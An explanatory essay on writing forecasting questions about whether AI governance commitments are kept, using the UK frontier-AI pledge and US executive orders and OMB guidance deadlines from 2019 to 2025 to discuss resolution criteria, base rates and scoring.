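# Designing resolvable forecasting questions about whether AI governance commitments are implemented

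## What makes a question about a commitment resolvable

A forecasting question is a question about the future to which people or machines assign probabilities and which somebody later settles. Online platforms have run such questions on elections, epidemics and wars for years, and some now ask about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The AI policy questions are based on commitments, which are stated promises or orders by governments, international meetings or companies to do something about AI. A commitment usually calls for a deliverable, such as a memorandum, a law or a safety framework. Forecasts of whether and when it will appear help people who have to plan around it, and once enough questions have been settled, the results show how often promises of a given kind are kept.

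A forecasting question about a commitment works only if someone can settle it afterwards. Forecasters call this settling "resolution" and the written test that governs it the "resolution criteria". These criteria are hard to write for commitments because the people who draft commitments often have reasons to leave the wording open to dispute.

### One British promise

Before the UK general election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes the pledge in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and urges the government to deliver it. After Labour won, the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, used softer wording on AI. Under the speech, ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the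 most powerful models (UK government, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024). The published text names a bill in square brackets after several other promises but not after this one, and it gives no date. The law firm Osborne Clarke inferred at the time that either the legislation was not ready or the government wanted to consult further.

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention an AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was "considering" how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services, to deal better with AI risks, but he announced no separate AI law (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled an amendment, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow (Telecompaper,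 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the new clause as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse.

Readers who agree on every event can still disagree about whether Labour has kept its promise, because they interpret "seek", "appropriate" and "binding" differently. One could reasonably say that Labour is keeping it, since ministers sought legislation, found a bill that could carry it, and wrote in powers that would bind developers. Another could reasonably say no because, as Smith explains, the clause reaches a developer when an energy company or a data centre relies on its model, which is not the same as regulating the handful of companies at the frontier. This second reader could add that in November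 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among its ten gaps. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, as reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Because the text sets no deadline, a third reader could fairly say that it is too early to judge.

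Commitments are often too unclear to rate. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found 12 of the first 43 Labour pledges it had assessed by November 2024 difficult or impossible to rate, because the wording was unclear or key details were missing (*Our new Government Tracker is live*). According to its *Government Tracker FAQs*, staff ask what a reasonable, fair-minded voter would have understood by a pledge and hold the government to that meaning even if ministers later offer another. They use the status "Unclear or disputed" for pledges they still can't rate. Fact checkers can settle a pledge's meaning after the event, but the writer of a forecasting question has to do so beforehand, because forecasters will base their probabilities on the text.

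### The parts of a question

A forecasting question usually has a headline, background, and resolution criteria that determine the answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes …* asked in its headline whether Congress would pass a law regulating AI systems or their development before 1 January 2026. Most people read the headline first, and some read nothing else. The background summarised the legal position and the bills then before Congress. For a Yes, the resolution criteria required both chambers to pass a bill and the President to sign it, or Congress to override a veto. The bill had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements, and go beyond general technology law. The criteria excluded, among other things, executive orders, research funding, study committees and bare definitions of AI.

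Most questions also name a resolution source, the document or body used to decide the outcome, and a fallback source in case the first one disappears. RAND named neither, which hardly matters for a question about whether a federal law passes. It did say that its staff would decide any case the criteria didn't cover according to the "spirit" of substantive regulation. The crowd's final forecast was 99% No, and the question resolved No.

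Even this careful text is ambiguous in places. The headline covers a law that merely "authorizes" regulation, but the criteria leave unclear whether an Act counts if it only tells an agency to write AI rules later. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the President signed in May 2025, bans the publication of non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. It mentions AI and prohibits a use of the technology, so it could count on a literal reading. RAND's staff excluded it in the background section as a law about content rather than AI systems. On Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, that exclusion would have belonged in the criteria, because there only the criteria decide the outcome and the background serves as context.

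A question also needs three dates. Forecasting starts on the opening date and ends on the closing date, and someone checks the outcome around the resolution date. Metaculus treats the listed resolution date as only an estimate, so the question's text must state the actual deadline (e.g. "before January 1, 2028").

### Stages of implementation

"Will the government implement its promise?" could mean at least six different things, because a commitment can be announced, drafted, published, in force, complied with, or having its intended effect. A Yes at one stage is weak evidence of a Yes at the next. The table gives a question about the British promise for each stage, all with the same deadline, say 1 January 2028.

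| Stage | What an observer can check | Question on the British promise |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A minister names the deliverable in a speech, order or press release | Will a King's Speech name a bill on frontier AI developers? |
| Drafted | A text exists, though outsiders may learn of it only through a leak | Will a department publish a draft bill for consultation? |
| Published | The final text is public; a British bill has become an Act | Will an Act that places duties on AI developers receive Royal Assent? |
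| In force | The duties bind | Will those duties have taken legal effect? |
| Complied with | The companies do what the text requires | Will the regulator report that every covered developer has submitted a model for testing? |
| Intended effect | The harm shrinks | Will AI-caused failures at essential services fall below their 2026 level? |

In practice, long gaps separate these stages. Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists an energy bill that the government promised in 2024 and had not introduced nearly two years later, and a ban on conversion practices for which even the promised draft had not appeared. A bill on the candour of public servants reached Parliament in September 2025, after the government's own deadline, and then needed a special motion to avoid lapsing at the end of the session. Labour also promised that the next generation would never legally buy cigarettes.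 The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026 and Full Fact marked the pledge "achieved", although the ban starts on 1 January 2027. If a question had asked whether Britain would "ban" such sales by the end of 2026, forecasters would have had to guess whether passing the Act was enough for a Yes.

Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, avoided this problem in a question on assisted dying. *Will Royal Assent be given to UK and/or Scottish parliamentary legislation legalizing …* (2025) depends on whether one formal act happens by one deadline. Its text calls the date on which the law would take effect "immaterial", so disputes about that date don't affect how the question resolves.

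### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test that the platform credits to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question is not ready if a clairvoyant who can see the entire future would still have to ask what the writer meant. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, and so does "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?", because states now seldom declare war and prefer terms such as "special operations".

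The British promise also fails this test. The clairvoyant can see the clause, its fate in Parliament and every inspection that follows, but she still cannot say whether this was "appropriate legislation". Metaculus suggests replacing the large question with several specific ones. Its examples for American decline include whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. For the British promise, one question might ask whether an Act that receives Royal Assent before a given date will empower a public body to require an AI developer to test a model. Another might ask whether such a body will have fined a developer.

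A resolvable question must pass the clairvoyance test, but passing is not enough. The clairvoyant sees confidential files and private meetings that the person who settles the question does not. "Will every covered developer comply in full during 2027?" could pass with good definitions and still be impossible for any human resolver to settle.

### Metaculus' rules for writers

Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough to deserve more time. This excludes many policy questions. Staff can check in a minute whether a bill has received Royal Assent, but checking whether 20 agencies have each appointed a suitable official would take too long unless another body has already counted the appointments. The question writer therefore has to find such a body first and name it as the source.

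A question that names a source can be about what the source reports or about what is true, and Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators consider which is meant. By default, Metaculus assumes that forecasters are predicting the truth and that the source is a convenient approximation, and its staff may replace a source that has become defunct or inadequate. A writer who cares about the source's own behaviour must say so. The distinction matters a lot for commitments, because the body that made the promise is often the one that reports on it. "Will the ministry report that it finished the review?" and "Will the ministry finish the review?" can have different answers.

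The headline must match the scope of the criteria. Moderators check this because forecasters skim, and because other people will quote the probability with only the headline. If the criteria accept any Act that mentions AI developers, a headline about Britain "regulating frontier AI" makes the forecast seem more significant than it is.

The checklist also warns against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, such as when a losing presidential candidate will "concede" or whether any US federal body will "conclude" that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A public figure under pressure will choose a vaguer word, and forecasters will then disagree about whether it counts. Metaculus makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, which may be why it hosts *Will "decision making under deep uncertainty" be mentioned in the UK Parliament* (2023). That question requires the phrase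 to come up in reference to AI before 2031 and stood at 45% among 22 forecasters. Most AI commitments offer no such term. Narayan told Parliament that the government was "considering" proposals and would "explore" ways to verify developers' claims, and a question on whether ministers will "commit to" either would depend on their exact wording. This makes the announcement stage the riskiest of the six to ask about, since an announcement consists only of words. A question about it should depend on a formal event, such as a bill's appearance in a list.

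The remaining rules are procedural, though each arose from a dispute. Writers should use absolute dates, state the time zone, and say what happens in edge cases or if the source stops publishing. They should leave resolution to Metaculus staff or an outside body, and never resolve questions themselves. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question after it opens, because people have already forecast on the old text.

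### How specifications fail

Ambiguity is a familiar reason that questions fail. When a key term has two reasonable meanings, careful forecasters end up predicting different things. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and stresses that ambiguity is unfair, because one group gets a bad score through no fault of its own. The forecast also loses its value, because the average blends answers to two questions. Labour's word "introducing" is an example. Introducing a bill starts its passage through Parliament, but to most voters introducing regulation means that the rules apply.

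Some questions are clear but don't cover every possible outcome. The guide *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question that resolves Yes if a journal article finds machine speech recognition better than human. It is unclear how that question should resolve if the article finds machines better in a few domains but worse in most. Metaculus had a subtler problem with a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The writer did not know that Facebook already had one, and the question resolved as ambiguous. Companies often restate existing practice as a new pledge, so a question about a company commitment should specify whether earlier action counts.

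A third kind of failure occurs when an event satisfies a question's text in a way that nobody had in mind. The same guide adapts a real question on whether an incident in the contested South China Sea would cause deaths, and points out that a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would resolve it Yes. Similarly, a large budget act with one binding sentence about AI in its annex could satisfy a question about AI law. Exclusions help prevent this, as do thresholds such as a minimum penalty or a named class of companies.

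The hardest failure to notice is a question that is clear and complete but doesn't measure what it was meant to measure. The exchange Tradesports once offered a contract on a North Korean missile test and made the US Department of Defense its only source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details, and the contract settled as No. A question on whether Britain will pass an "Artificial Intelligence Act" has the same defect, because it would resolve No even if the cyber bill gave ministers every power that Labour promised. *Best practices for question writing* describes a related problem, in which a question asks about the right event but the answer depends on the wrong cause. Forecasters who had to predict when a program would beat humans at the game Angry Birds noticed that few people were still entering the annual competition, so the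 forecast measured interest in the contest more than progress in AI. Questions with deadlines for government reports run the same risk, because the answer may depend far more on one official's workload, or on a shutdown, than on the policy.

When a flaw in a question surfaces only at the end, the resolver may have to cancel the question. Since April 2023, Metaculus has labelled cancelled questions "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question cannot be resolved from them. Neither counts towards anyone's score. On a prediction market, where people hold contracts that pay out on the result, the same flaw leads to a dispute over money.

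Metaculus also warns against lopsided questions, which can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled because nothing could trigger a No. A high burden of proof biases a question towards No instead. For example, "Will evidence emerge that a company broke its safety pledge?" leans towards No largely regardless of the company's conduct.

### Scoring the forecasts

Settled questions allow scoring, and the commonest measure is the Brier score. Take the probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), square the difference, and average over all questions. Lower is better. For a forecaster who gives 90% to a memorandum appearing on time:

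- The memorandum appears: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- It does not appear: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

One correct and one incorrect forecast, each made with 90% confidence, have an average Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always forecasting 50%. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports scores of 0.107 for its own weighted model and 0.108 for the plain community forecast.

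Such numbers mean little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome happened in comparable past cases. Suppose 5 of 100 promised laws pass on time. A forecaster who knows only this rate and says 5% every time scores 0.0475, less than half of Metaculus' figure. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration is desirable, but it does not show that a forecaster can tell which promises will be kept.

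Choosing the reference class, or set of comparable cases, also takes care. Of the first 43 government pledges Full Fact rated, it judged 5 achieved, about 12%. That would be a very poor base rate for pledges over a whole parliament, because the government was then about four months old.

### Easy questions and important ones

The early, formal stages of a commitment are the easiest to check, but people mostly care about the late ones. Royal Assent leaves a public record with a date. Finding out whether a developer tested its model honestly, or whether the testing prevented anything, takes an investigation, and two competent investigators may disagree. A writer who strictly follows the 15-minute rule will therefore write many questions about documents and few about conduct. These questions will resolve cleanly, but they may make governments look better than they should, because a ministry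 can publish a document with little substance on the due date.

Question writers can rely on judgement when resolving a question. RAND does this to a small degree by appealing to the spirit of its criteria. Metaculus goes further for questions it thinks could rank among its most important 1%, naming an individual or a panel to resolve them. Forecasters must then predict the judge's decision as well as the events themselves. Metaculus otherwise follows the written text wherever it can, which seems the better default for a large group of strangers because they can all read the text but can't all know what the writer intended.

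The other way is to ask a series of linked questions. Metaculus offers conditional pairs, which ask for the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not. A writer could ask whether an Act giving ministers power to order tests of AI models will receive Royal Assent by the end of 2027, and then, if it does, whether the regulator will publish a first order within 12 months. A forecaster who gives the first a 40% chance and the second 50% implies a 20% chance that both will happen. Each question has its own date and public document. But if the Act fails, Metaculus annuls the second forecast, and nobody learns how accurate it was.

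## US federal AI directives from 2019 to 2025: how much was done, and how late

Some of the best evidence on whether governments keep AI commitments comes from the United States. Since 2019, presidents and Congress have given federal agencies many AI tasks, often with deadlines counted in days, and researchers at Stanford University have checked them one by one. Most of the tasks come from executive orders, which are written instructions from the president that bind agencies until a president revokes them. Outsiders cannot enforce these orders. For example, the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), on trustworthy AI in government, includes standard clauses that make its duties subject to available funds and give nobody a right to enforce them in court. An agency that misses a deadline in such an order usually faces criticism at most.

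### Three early mandates

A Stanford group released its first count of completed tasks in December 2022. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) is the academic version. The count covered three mandates from President Trump's first term: Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, on American leadership in AI; Executive Order 13960; and the AI in Government Act, which became law in December 2020.

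Lawrence and colleagues broke the three texts into 45 requirements, one for each instruction such as "shall publish" or "shall review". They called a requirement time-boxed if it had a date, open-ended if it called for an action without one, and ongoing if it called for continuing effort without a specific product. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for signs that agencies had carried out each requirement. They interpreted ambiguous wording in the agencies' favour.

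The researchers could confirm that agencies had implemented about 27% of the 45 requirements. Agencies had failed to implement another 16% (7) by the deadline, and for the remaining 58% (26) the public record did not show whether they had. The paper's text gives 11 implemented requirements, but its percentages and total of 45 fit only if there were 12. If agencies had implemented all 26 unconfirmed requirements, the true rate would have been 84%. A question on whether agencies would implement most of the three mandates' requirements could therefore have resolved either way, depending on how the resolver treated missing evidence.

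In the two orders, requirements with a deadline and a specific deliverable were completed more often than the rest. But agencies missed all four of the Act's deadlines, which fell between May 2021 and July 2022. Many of the completed items were also late. For example, a report to the president on cloud computing for AI research arrived about 16 months after its due date.

It is hard to say how many agencies complied with the 2019 order. Agencies with power to regulate AI had to publish a plan, which was due in May 2021. Lawrence and colleagues found plans from 5 of 41 agencies (12%) in November 2022. The 41 is their own estimate, because nobody had published a list of the agencies the order covered, and a member of the responsible committee did not answer when they asked. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed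 11 statutes that let it regulate AI applications and four planned regulatory actions. A question on whether each department would publish a plan would have resolved Yes for both.

The 2020 order also required agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76% had not published one. Among 37 large parent agencies, the figure was 57%. But no official text explained whether an agency that used no AI had to file an empty inventory, so outsiders could not tell whether an agency without one had disobeyed the order or used no AI.

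Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of experts, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague mandates and unclear reporting lines. They cited Bolton, Potter and Thrower, who analysed 22,000 regulations under White House review and found that vacant posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads hindered even a president's priority rules. The explanation fits AI, where agencies struggle to hire, but the count doesn't show whether an agency lacked the people or had other priorities.

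### The 150 requirements of Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Biden signed a much larger order, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its partners split the order into 150 requirements and set up a public tracker. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) reports that 108 of the requirements had deadlines, and that 94% of those deadlines fell within a year. It suggests that the short deadlines might reflect work already under way, or a wish to finish before an election that could lead to the order's revocation.

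The first 21 requirements were due by 28 January 2024, 90 days after the AI executive order was signed. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* reported the White House's announcement that agencies had met every 90-day target. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked the same 21 requirements. It verified 11 as fully implemented (52%), found 8 in progress (38%) and could not confirm the other 2 (10%).

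The two counts differ mainly because they apply different tests. Stanford HAI's tracker marked a requirement "implemented" only if there was sufficient public evidence of full implementation beyond the White House's fact sheet. It used "in progress" where an agency had done part of the task, where the extent of its progress was unclear, or where the requirement called for continuing action. Anything else was "not verifiably implemented". For each requirement, the tracker listed the White House's position, the responsible agency's position and the outside evidence in separate status columns.

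In one line of the tracker, the White House and the researchers both had their facts right but gave different statuses. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. The White House listed this as done because Commerce had invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. The researchers marked it "in progress" because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to report and the duty to collect reports had no end date.

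Other gaps came from a lack of public information. The Transportation Department was supposed to have set up a working group on AI, but the researchers found nothing about it beyond the fact sheet. The Department of Homeland Security kept agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure private with good reason, since even a list of the agencies that had failed to finish could have helped an attacker.

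Stanford's summary reported a 90% success rate by adding the 8 items in progress to the 11 complete ones, while a later HAI page gave only the 52% that were complete. A question that relied on "Stanford's assessment" without naming a category would have had two defensible answers. A writer who uses a tracker as the resolution source needs to name the exact column and label that count.

At 180 days, 69 requirements had fallen due, and the White House again claimed that all were complete. Stanford HAI's researchers confirmed 49, or 71% (*Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*). In October 2024 the White House claimed that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on schedule, more than a hundred in all (Axios, *AI executive order hits 1 year mark*, 2024). No outside count of those actions exists, because HAI last updated the tracker's statuses in June 2024. The best independent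 support for the White House came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whose staff can question officials directly. GAO chose 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found all 13 fully implemented (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, 2025). That suggests that some of Stanford's unconfirmed items were finished but unpublished, although GAO's sample left out the regulatory tasks that were hardest to assess.

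### What revocation does to open questions

Shortly before the 2024 election, Brad Carson, who led the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that it would make no sense for the winner to "throw those specs away and start from scratch". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The revocation did not affect questions about publication by an earlier date, such as those about a memorandum that appeared in March 2024. Questions about later deadlines became almost certain to resolve No. Few questions were at risk, because only about six of the order's deadlines fell more than a year after signing, the latest no later than June 2025. An order with longer deadlines would have put many more at risk.

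Questions about duties in force are trickier, because a duty can outlast the order that created it. Biden's order led to a requirement for each agency to have a chief AI officer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still listed that duty as a current federal requirement in July 2025, after the order was gone, because the new administration's guidance had its own version. "Will agencies still have to appoint a chief AI officer under Executive Order 14110?" would have resolved No, but without "under Executive Order 14110" it would have resolved Yes. The old guidance also outlasted the order by ten weeks, because President Trump's replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), gave officials 60 days to revise Biden-era guidance on agencies' use of AI instead of canceling it.

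The criteria should therefore specify how a question resolves if the order is revoked. For a question of the form "Will X appear by this date?", resolving No is better than annulling. Revocation is one of the main ways these commitments fail, and annulling every such question would leave a record of only the orders that survived. Annulment suits a question explicitly conditional on the order staying in force.

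Revoking an order can also remove a question's resolution source. HAI stopped updating its tracker when the order was revoked. The government's AI.gov site had already stopped listing AI policy actions across agencies and turned largely to recruitment. A question due to resolve from either source would have needed a fallback.

### OMB guidance: due dates and issue dates

Completion counts show little about lateness, which is easier to see by following one body that has repeatedly had the same kind of task. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and tells agencies how to carry out presidential policy, is one such body. The table lists its main AI guidance tasks since 2019, with due dates calculated from the number of days allowed in each order or law.

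| Required by | Deliverable | Due | Issued | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (Feb 2019) | Memorandum on regulating AI (M-21-06) | 10 Aug 2019 | 17 Nov 2020 | 465 |
| Executive Order 13960 (Dec 2020) | Public roadmap of planned AI guidance | 1 Jun 2021 | Not found by Nov 2022 | Over 500, perhaps never |
| AI in Government Act (Dec 2020) | Guidance on agencies' use and purchase of AI | Autumn 2021 | 28 Mar 2024 (M-24-10) | About 900 |
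| Executive Order 14110 (Oct 2023) | Guidance on agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) | 28 Mar 2024 | 28 Mar 2024 | 0 |
| Executive Order 14110 (Oct 2023) | Rules for AI contracts (M-24-18) | 24 Sep 2024 | 24 Sep 2024 | 0 |
| Executive Order 14179 (Jan 2025) | Revisions of both (M-25-21, M-25-22) | 24 Mar 2025 | 3 Apr 2025 | 10 |
| Executive Order 14319 (Jul 2025) | Guidance on buying "unbiased" AI (M-26-04) | 20 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 21 |

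The table leaves out smaller OMB tasks and the December 2025 order on state AI laws, which assigned most of its tasks to other agencies. Two rows involve a judgement. The table counts the roadmap as missing, although Lawrence and colleagues noted that an item in a 2021 federal data plan could arguably count as one. M-24-10 appears in two rows because it was the first OMB memorandum on agencies' own use of AI, so it also counts as the one due under the 2020 Act.

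The issue date is the date on the document, which is not always the day it became public. M-24-18 is dated 24 September 2024, its deadline, but the White House released it on 3 October. A question about that deadline would have resolved Yes if it said "issued by" and No if it said "published by". Drafts add another date. OMB released a draft of its first memorandum for comment in January 2020 (OMB (2020)), 156 days after the final memorandum was due, and took ten more months to finish it. In 2023 the draft of M-24-10 appeared two days after Biden's order, and the final version followed on the last permitted day (OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024)). A draft that exists on signing day is a good sign, though the 2020 example shows that a draft does not guarantee a quick finish.

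Secondary sources often get these dates slightly wrong. Lawrence and colleagues call the first memorandum about 16 months late, but 465 days is closer to 15. Wang and colleagues give 27 September 2024 as the deadline for agencies' plans under M-24-10, but 180 days from 28 March is 24 September. A plan posted on 26 September would be on time by the first date and late by the second. Official documents also contain errors. A footnote in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, refers to Executive Order 14139 instead of 14319. A question should state the calendar date itself so that the resolver doesn't have to calculate it.

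Some deadlines also depend on when earlier work is finished. OMB had 180 days from the issue of M-24-10 to produce the contract rules, so a late M-24-10 would have pushed back the deadline for those rules too. The AI inventories were delayed in this way. A council of agency technology chiefs had 60 days from December 2020 to publish instructions for them but took until autumn 2021. Agencies therefore received a deadline of March 2022, and those that met it were on time only under the revised schedule.

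The causes of delay are seldom public, but a government shutdown probably explains some of the 21-day delay in issuing M-26-04. The White House list of OMB memoranda includes one on the status of agency operations dated 30 September 2025 and one on reopening agencies dated 12 November, so the shutdown took up 43 of the 120 days allowed and ended eight days before the deadline. It may not explain the whole delay, because OMB still issued a memorandum on deregulation during the shutdown, on 21 October.

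### From the table to a probability

The simplest base rate is the share of documents OMB had issued by a given time. It issued 2 of 7 by the deadline (29%) and 4 of 7 within 30 days after it (57%). The share was still 57% at 180 days.

The count must include the roadmap even though it never appeared, because on signing day nobody knows which deliverable will never arrive. Dropping it would raise the on-time share to 2 of 6 and make every commitment in the sample look certain to arrive eventually. Statisticians call the roadmap's delay censored, meaning that it is known only to exceed some length. The roadmap still counts as a No on questions with fixed dates, because it had not appeared by its deadline, or 30 or 180 days later. The average delay can't be calculated while one delay has no known end. The median delay is 21 days, but it doesn't show how widely the cases vary, because four deliverables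 arrived within three weeks and the other three took over a year or never came.

Seven cases are too few to trust the raw shares. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns 2 of 7 into 3 of 9, or 33%. It also prevents forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. If, as the rule assumes, every underlying rate was equally plausible before the data came in, there is a 90% chance that OMB's true on-time rate lies between about 11% and 60%. For issue within 30 days, the range is 29% to 81%. If anything, these ranges are too narrow, because the rows are not independent. One memorandum fills two of them, and the same office did all the work.

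The chance also changes as time passes without a document. Splitting the table into three stages and applying the correction to the cases still open at each one shows how.

| Stage | Cases still open | Issued in this stage | Corrected chance | Chance of issue by the end of the stage, seen from signing day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the deadline | 7 | 2 | 3/9 = 33% | 33% |
| 1 to 30 days late | 5 | 2 | 3/7 = 43% | 62% |
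| 31 to 180 days late | 3 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% | 70% |

The last column combines the estimates for each stage. A third of documents arrive on time. Of the remaining two-thirds, 43% arrive in the next 30 days, which adds 29 points and brings the total to 62%. Of the 38% still missing, a fifth arrive by day 180, which brings it to 70%. This is higher than the raw 57% because the correction pulls each stage towards even odds, and the final stage has only three cases, none of which arrived by day 180. The 70% is therefore uncertain, and a forecaster who knew nothing else might reasonably go as low as 60%.

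The pattern in the middle column matters more than the exact figures. An agency that misses a deadline with a nearly finished document usually needs only a few more weeks. After that, most of the remaining documents are ones nobody is working on, so the monthly chance of delivery falls sharply.

### A worked example

Suppose the president signs an order on 4 January 2027 that gives OMB 120 days, until 4 May, to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI agents. A platform opens three questions on whether OMB will issue the guidance by 4 May, by 3 June (30 days late) and by 31 October (180 days late).

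On signing day the table gives a 33% chance of a document by 4 May, 62% by 3 June and 70% by 31 October. If 4 May passes without a document, the first question resolves No. The chance for 3 June drops to 43%, the figure for a case that has just missed its deadline, and the chance for 31 October drops to 54%, which is 43% plus a fifth of the remaining 57%. If 3 June also passes without a document, the chance for 31 October falls to 20%. A forecaster still at 70% in mid-June because the guidance "must be nearly ready" would be ignoring the strongest evidence available, which is that both dates passed without a document.

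The same method can be tested on the last row of the table, using only the six earlier rows that existed when the president signed the order on "unbiased" AI on 23 July 2025. Two of the six had met their deadlines, which gives a corrected 38% chance that OMB would meet its own. One of the four that missed had arrived within 30 days, which gives a 33% chance that OMB would do the same if it missed, and a 58% chance overall that it would issue the memorandum by 20 December. OMB missed the deadline and issued the memorandum 21 days late. The Brier score is 0.14 for the 38% forecast and 0.17 for the 58% forecast, against 0.25 for a coin flip. One test is weak evidence, and the method did not account for the government shutdown, which a forecaster following the news in October would have used to lower the 38%.

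### Choosing the reference class

OMB's record is only one possible set of comparable cases. The others in this section give answers from 0% to 100%.

| Past cases | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines in the AI in Government Act | 0 of 4 met | 0% |
| Agency AI plans under Executive Order 13859 | 5 of 41 published 18 months after the due date | 12% |
| OMB guidance, 2019 to 2025 | 2 of 7 on time | 29% |
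| Executive Order 14110, due within 90 days | 11 of 21 verified as complete | 52% |
| Executive Order 14110, due within 180 days | 49 of 69 verified as complete | 71% |
| Plans under M-24-10, 24 major agencies | 19 of 24 on time | 79% |
| GAO's sample from Executive Order 14110 | 13 of 13 complete | 100% |

Some rows show how many tasks were done on time, some show how many were done by a later date, and Stanford's two show how many could be verified by outsiders. Stanford's figures suit a question that resolves from public documents, because such a question would resolve No even if the task had been done in secret. GAO's figure is a closer fit for a question that a well-placed official will resolve.

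After the type of evidence, the most useful thing to match is probably which administration gave the instruction and which had to carry it out. In the OMB table, Trump's first administration left two tasks to Biden's, the roadmap and the guidance required by the 2020 Act, and neither document appeared within 180 days of its deadline. The other five tasks fell due under the president who had ordered them. OMB met two of those five deadlines and had issued four of the five documents within 30 days of the deadline, or 71% after correction. The fifth, the 2019 memorandum, was 465 days late. Two inherited cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a new administration has little reason to finish its predecessor's work. Forecasts for deadlines that fall after a change of administration should therefore start well below the general rate. The order in the worked example was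 signed and due under one president, so its 62% forecast for 3 June could reasonably rise to about two-thirds.

Recent cases point in the same direction. All four OMB tasks ordered since 2023 were complete within three weeks of the deadline. Using only these four as the reference class could give an 83% probability of issue within 30 days, which seems too confident for so few cases, especially as one task revised existing guidance and another built on an early draft.

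Outside OMB, federal agencies are often slow to act even when they agree on what to do. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting their AI requirements, and ten of the agencies agreed with the recommendations. By July 2025 three agencies had carried out 4 of the 35. Recommendations carry no fixed date, so this measures follow-through more than lateness, but it fits the wider tendency of questions about announced plans to resolve No. European deadlines for AI rules have also slipped, but lawmakers there changed the dates, so those cases belong in a separate reference class.

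Forecasters can best avoid choosing a reference class for its convenient rate by settling on the class before looking at the rate. When two classes seem equally apt, averaging their rates is safer than picking one. For a new agency-wide plan, a forecaster undecided between OMB's 29% and the major agencies' 79% would start near 54%, then adjust for what is known about the case.

### Does public tracking speed delivery?

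The Stanford researchers think their work improved compliance. They wrote that after the first tracker appeared in 2022, more agencies began to meet their requirements, and Congress responded with hearings and requests for regular updates. Biden's order then had clearer tasks, named officials and firm dates, and OMB made agencies post their AI inventories at a standard web address. Wang and colleagues reported an improvement from 12% of agencies publishing plans under the 2019 order to 86% of large agencies (30 of 35) publishing either plans or statements that they used no AI under M-24-10.

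The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 12% includes many small regulators and was measured 18 months after the deadline, while the 86% covers only large agencies and was measured about three weeks after theirs. The change looks bigger in a fairer comparison limited to the 24 major agencies. The five agencies that had published by 2022 were all among these 24, and in 2024 all 24 published, 19 of them on time. However, the 2019 order may not have covered all 24.

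The improvement is real, but tracking is only one possible cause. By 2024 AI had become a much larger political issue, the president had made the order a personal priority, and the instructions were better written. The people who credit the tracker also built it. OMB's later record fits their account. It met both deadlines that fell while HAI was updating the tracker and missed both that fell after HAI stopped, by 10 and 21 days. But a new administration and a government shutdown came in the same period, and four cases are too few to separate the effects.

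Tracking may also improve what agencies publish more than what they do. Of the chief AI officers publicly named by October 2024, 89% already held another senior post, such as chief information officer. The appointments satisfied the mandate, but Wang and colleagues doubted whether people with two jobs could give AI governance the attention it needed. Counting appointments alone would have suggested near-complete success among large agencies, since 94% had named someone.

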